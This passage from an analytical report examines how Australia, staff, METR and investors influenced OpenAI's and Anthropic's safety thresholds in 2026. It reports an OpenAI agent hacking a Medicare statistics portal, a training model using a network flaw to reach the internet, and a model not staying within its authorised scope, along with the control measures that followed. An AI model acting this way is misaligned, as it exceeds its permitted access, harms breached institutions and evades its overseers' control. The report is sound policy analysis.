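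Astra's possible Critical rating was a separate cause. The model had not taken part in the attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also said its changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The breach clearly led to the immediate limits on tools, and Astra's abilities to the extra controls on the model. OpenAI gave both as reasons for its two-week training pause, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

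A second escape led to a longer halt. On 20 September a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off its research models' output within 35 seconds. It also thinks developers should now train frontier models without live internet access.

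At the end of September Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Holding the model back was a stronger step than the Critical rating, which had delayed the original Astra by only a few weeks. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for three kinds of ability, and staying within instructions is not one of them. OpenAI held the model back mainly because of its own judgement of how the model behaved. An outside state that bargained only over the wording of the High and Critical thresholds would have missed the standard that mattered most in this case.

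### What Australia obtained

Australia's experience shows what a government can get from a developer that has harmed it. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct what followed.

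OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. If Australia had set a five-day deadline like the one in the EU Code, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 17 August at the latest.

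Parliament obtained testimony quickly. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a hearing on 6 October and apologised. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

The inquiry also produced information useful to other countries. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for more incidents. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites.

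Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and would monitor new models more closely during training. OpenAI probably made the notification promise in response to the anger in Australia. It had already announced much of the extra monitoring on 18 August, three weeks before it told Australia about the breach, so Australian pressure cannot have caused that part.

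Australia had some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic beyond embarrassing them. Both had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power from large data centres still awaiting clearance there, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches. Such a law would burden them much less than a stricter threshold, and the Australian government also wanted their investment.

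Later in October the leaders of the parliamentary committee recommended independent safety audits and mandatory incident reports. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing ABC News, says they also wanted any company training frontier models in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to new models. A developer could avoid this condition by using its Australian data centres only to serve customers.

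The Australian government plans to pass AI safety legislation in 2027. So far, it has obtained testimony, information and a promise of faster warnings. None of the published changes alters the level at which OpenAI considers a model dangerous.

### Staff, evaluators and investors

Staff pressure has affected what Anthropic's leaders say, but its effect on thresholds is harder to show. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and for independent evaluators inside the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). More than a thousand employees of frontier developers had already asked in their July letter for ways to slow down, so Amodei had several reasons to write the essay.

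In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

METR's work at Anthropic may have had a more direct effect. In August Anthropic reported that its models had not crossed its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

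METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own AI, and that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, so the evidence didn't settle whether Anthropic had reached it.

Two weeks later Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article relaying the Financial Times. If the report is right, METR's findings are a plausible cause, but Anthropic had its own data and may have reached the same conclusion without them. Coxon's resignation did not prompt METR's review, because the review took 11 weeks and must have begun by 20 August.

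The activation also came in the week that Anthropic listed on the stock market and was valued at $1.75 trillion. New shareholders will probably press the company for profits, yet it appears to have tightened its safeguards just as it was trying to attract them. This is some evidence that Anthropic's own judgement can still outweigh commercial pressure, at least when that judgement calls for stronger protection rather than a halt.

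Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The Australian or Kenyan government would therefore have to rely largely on METR's word to argue that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.
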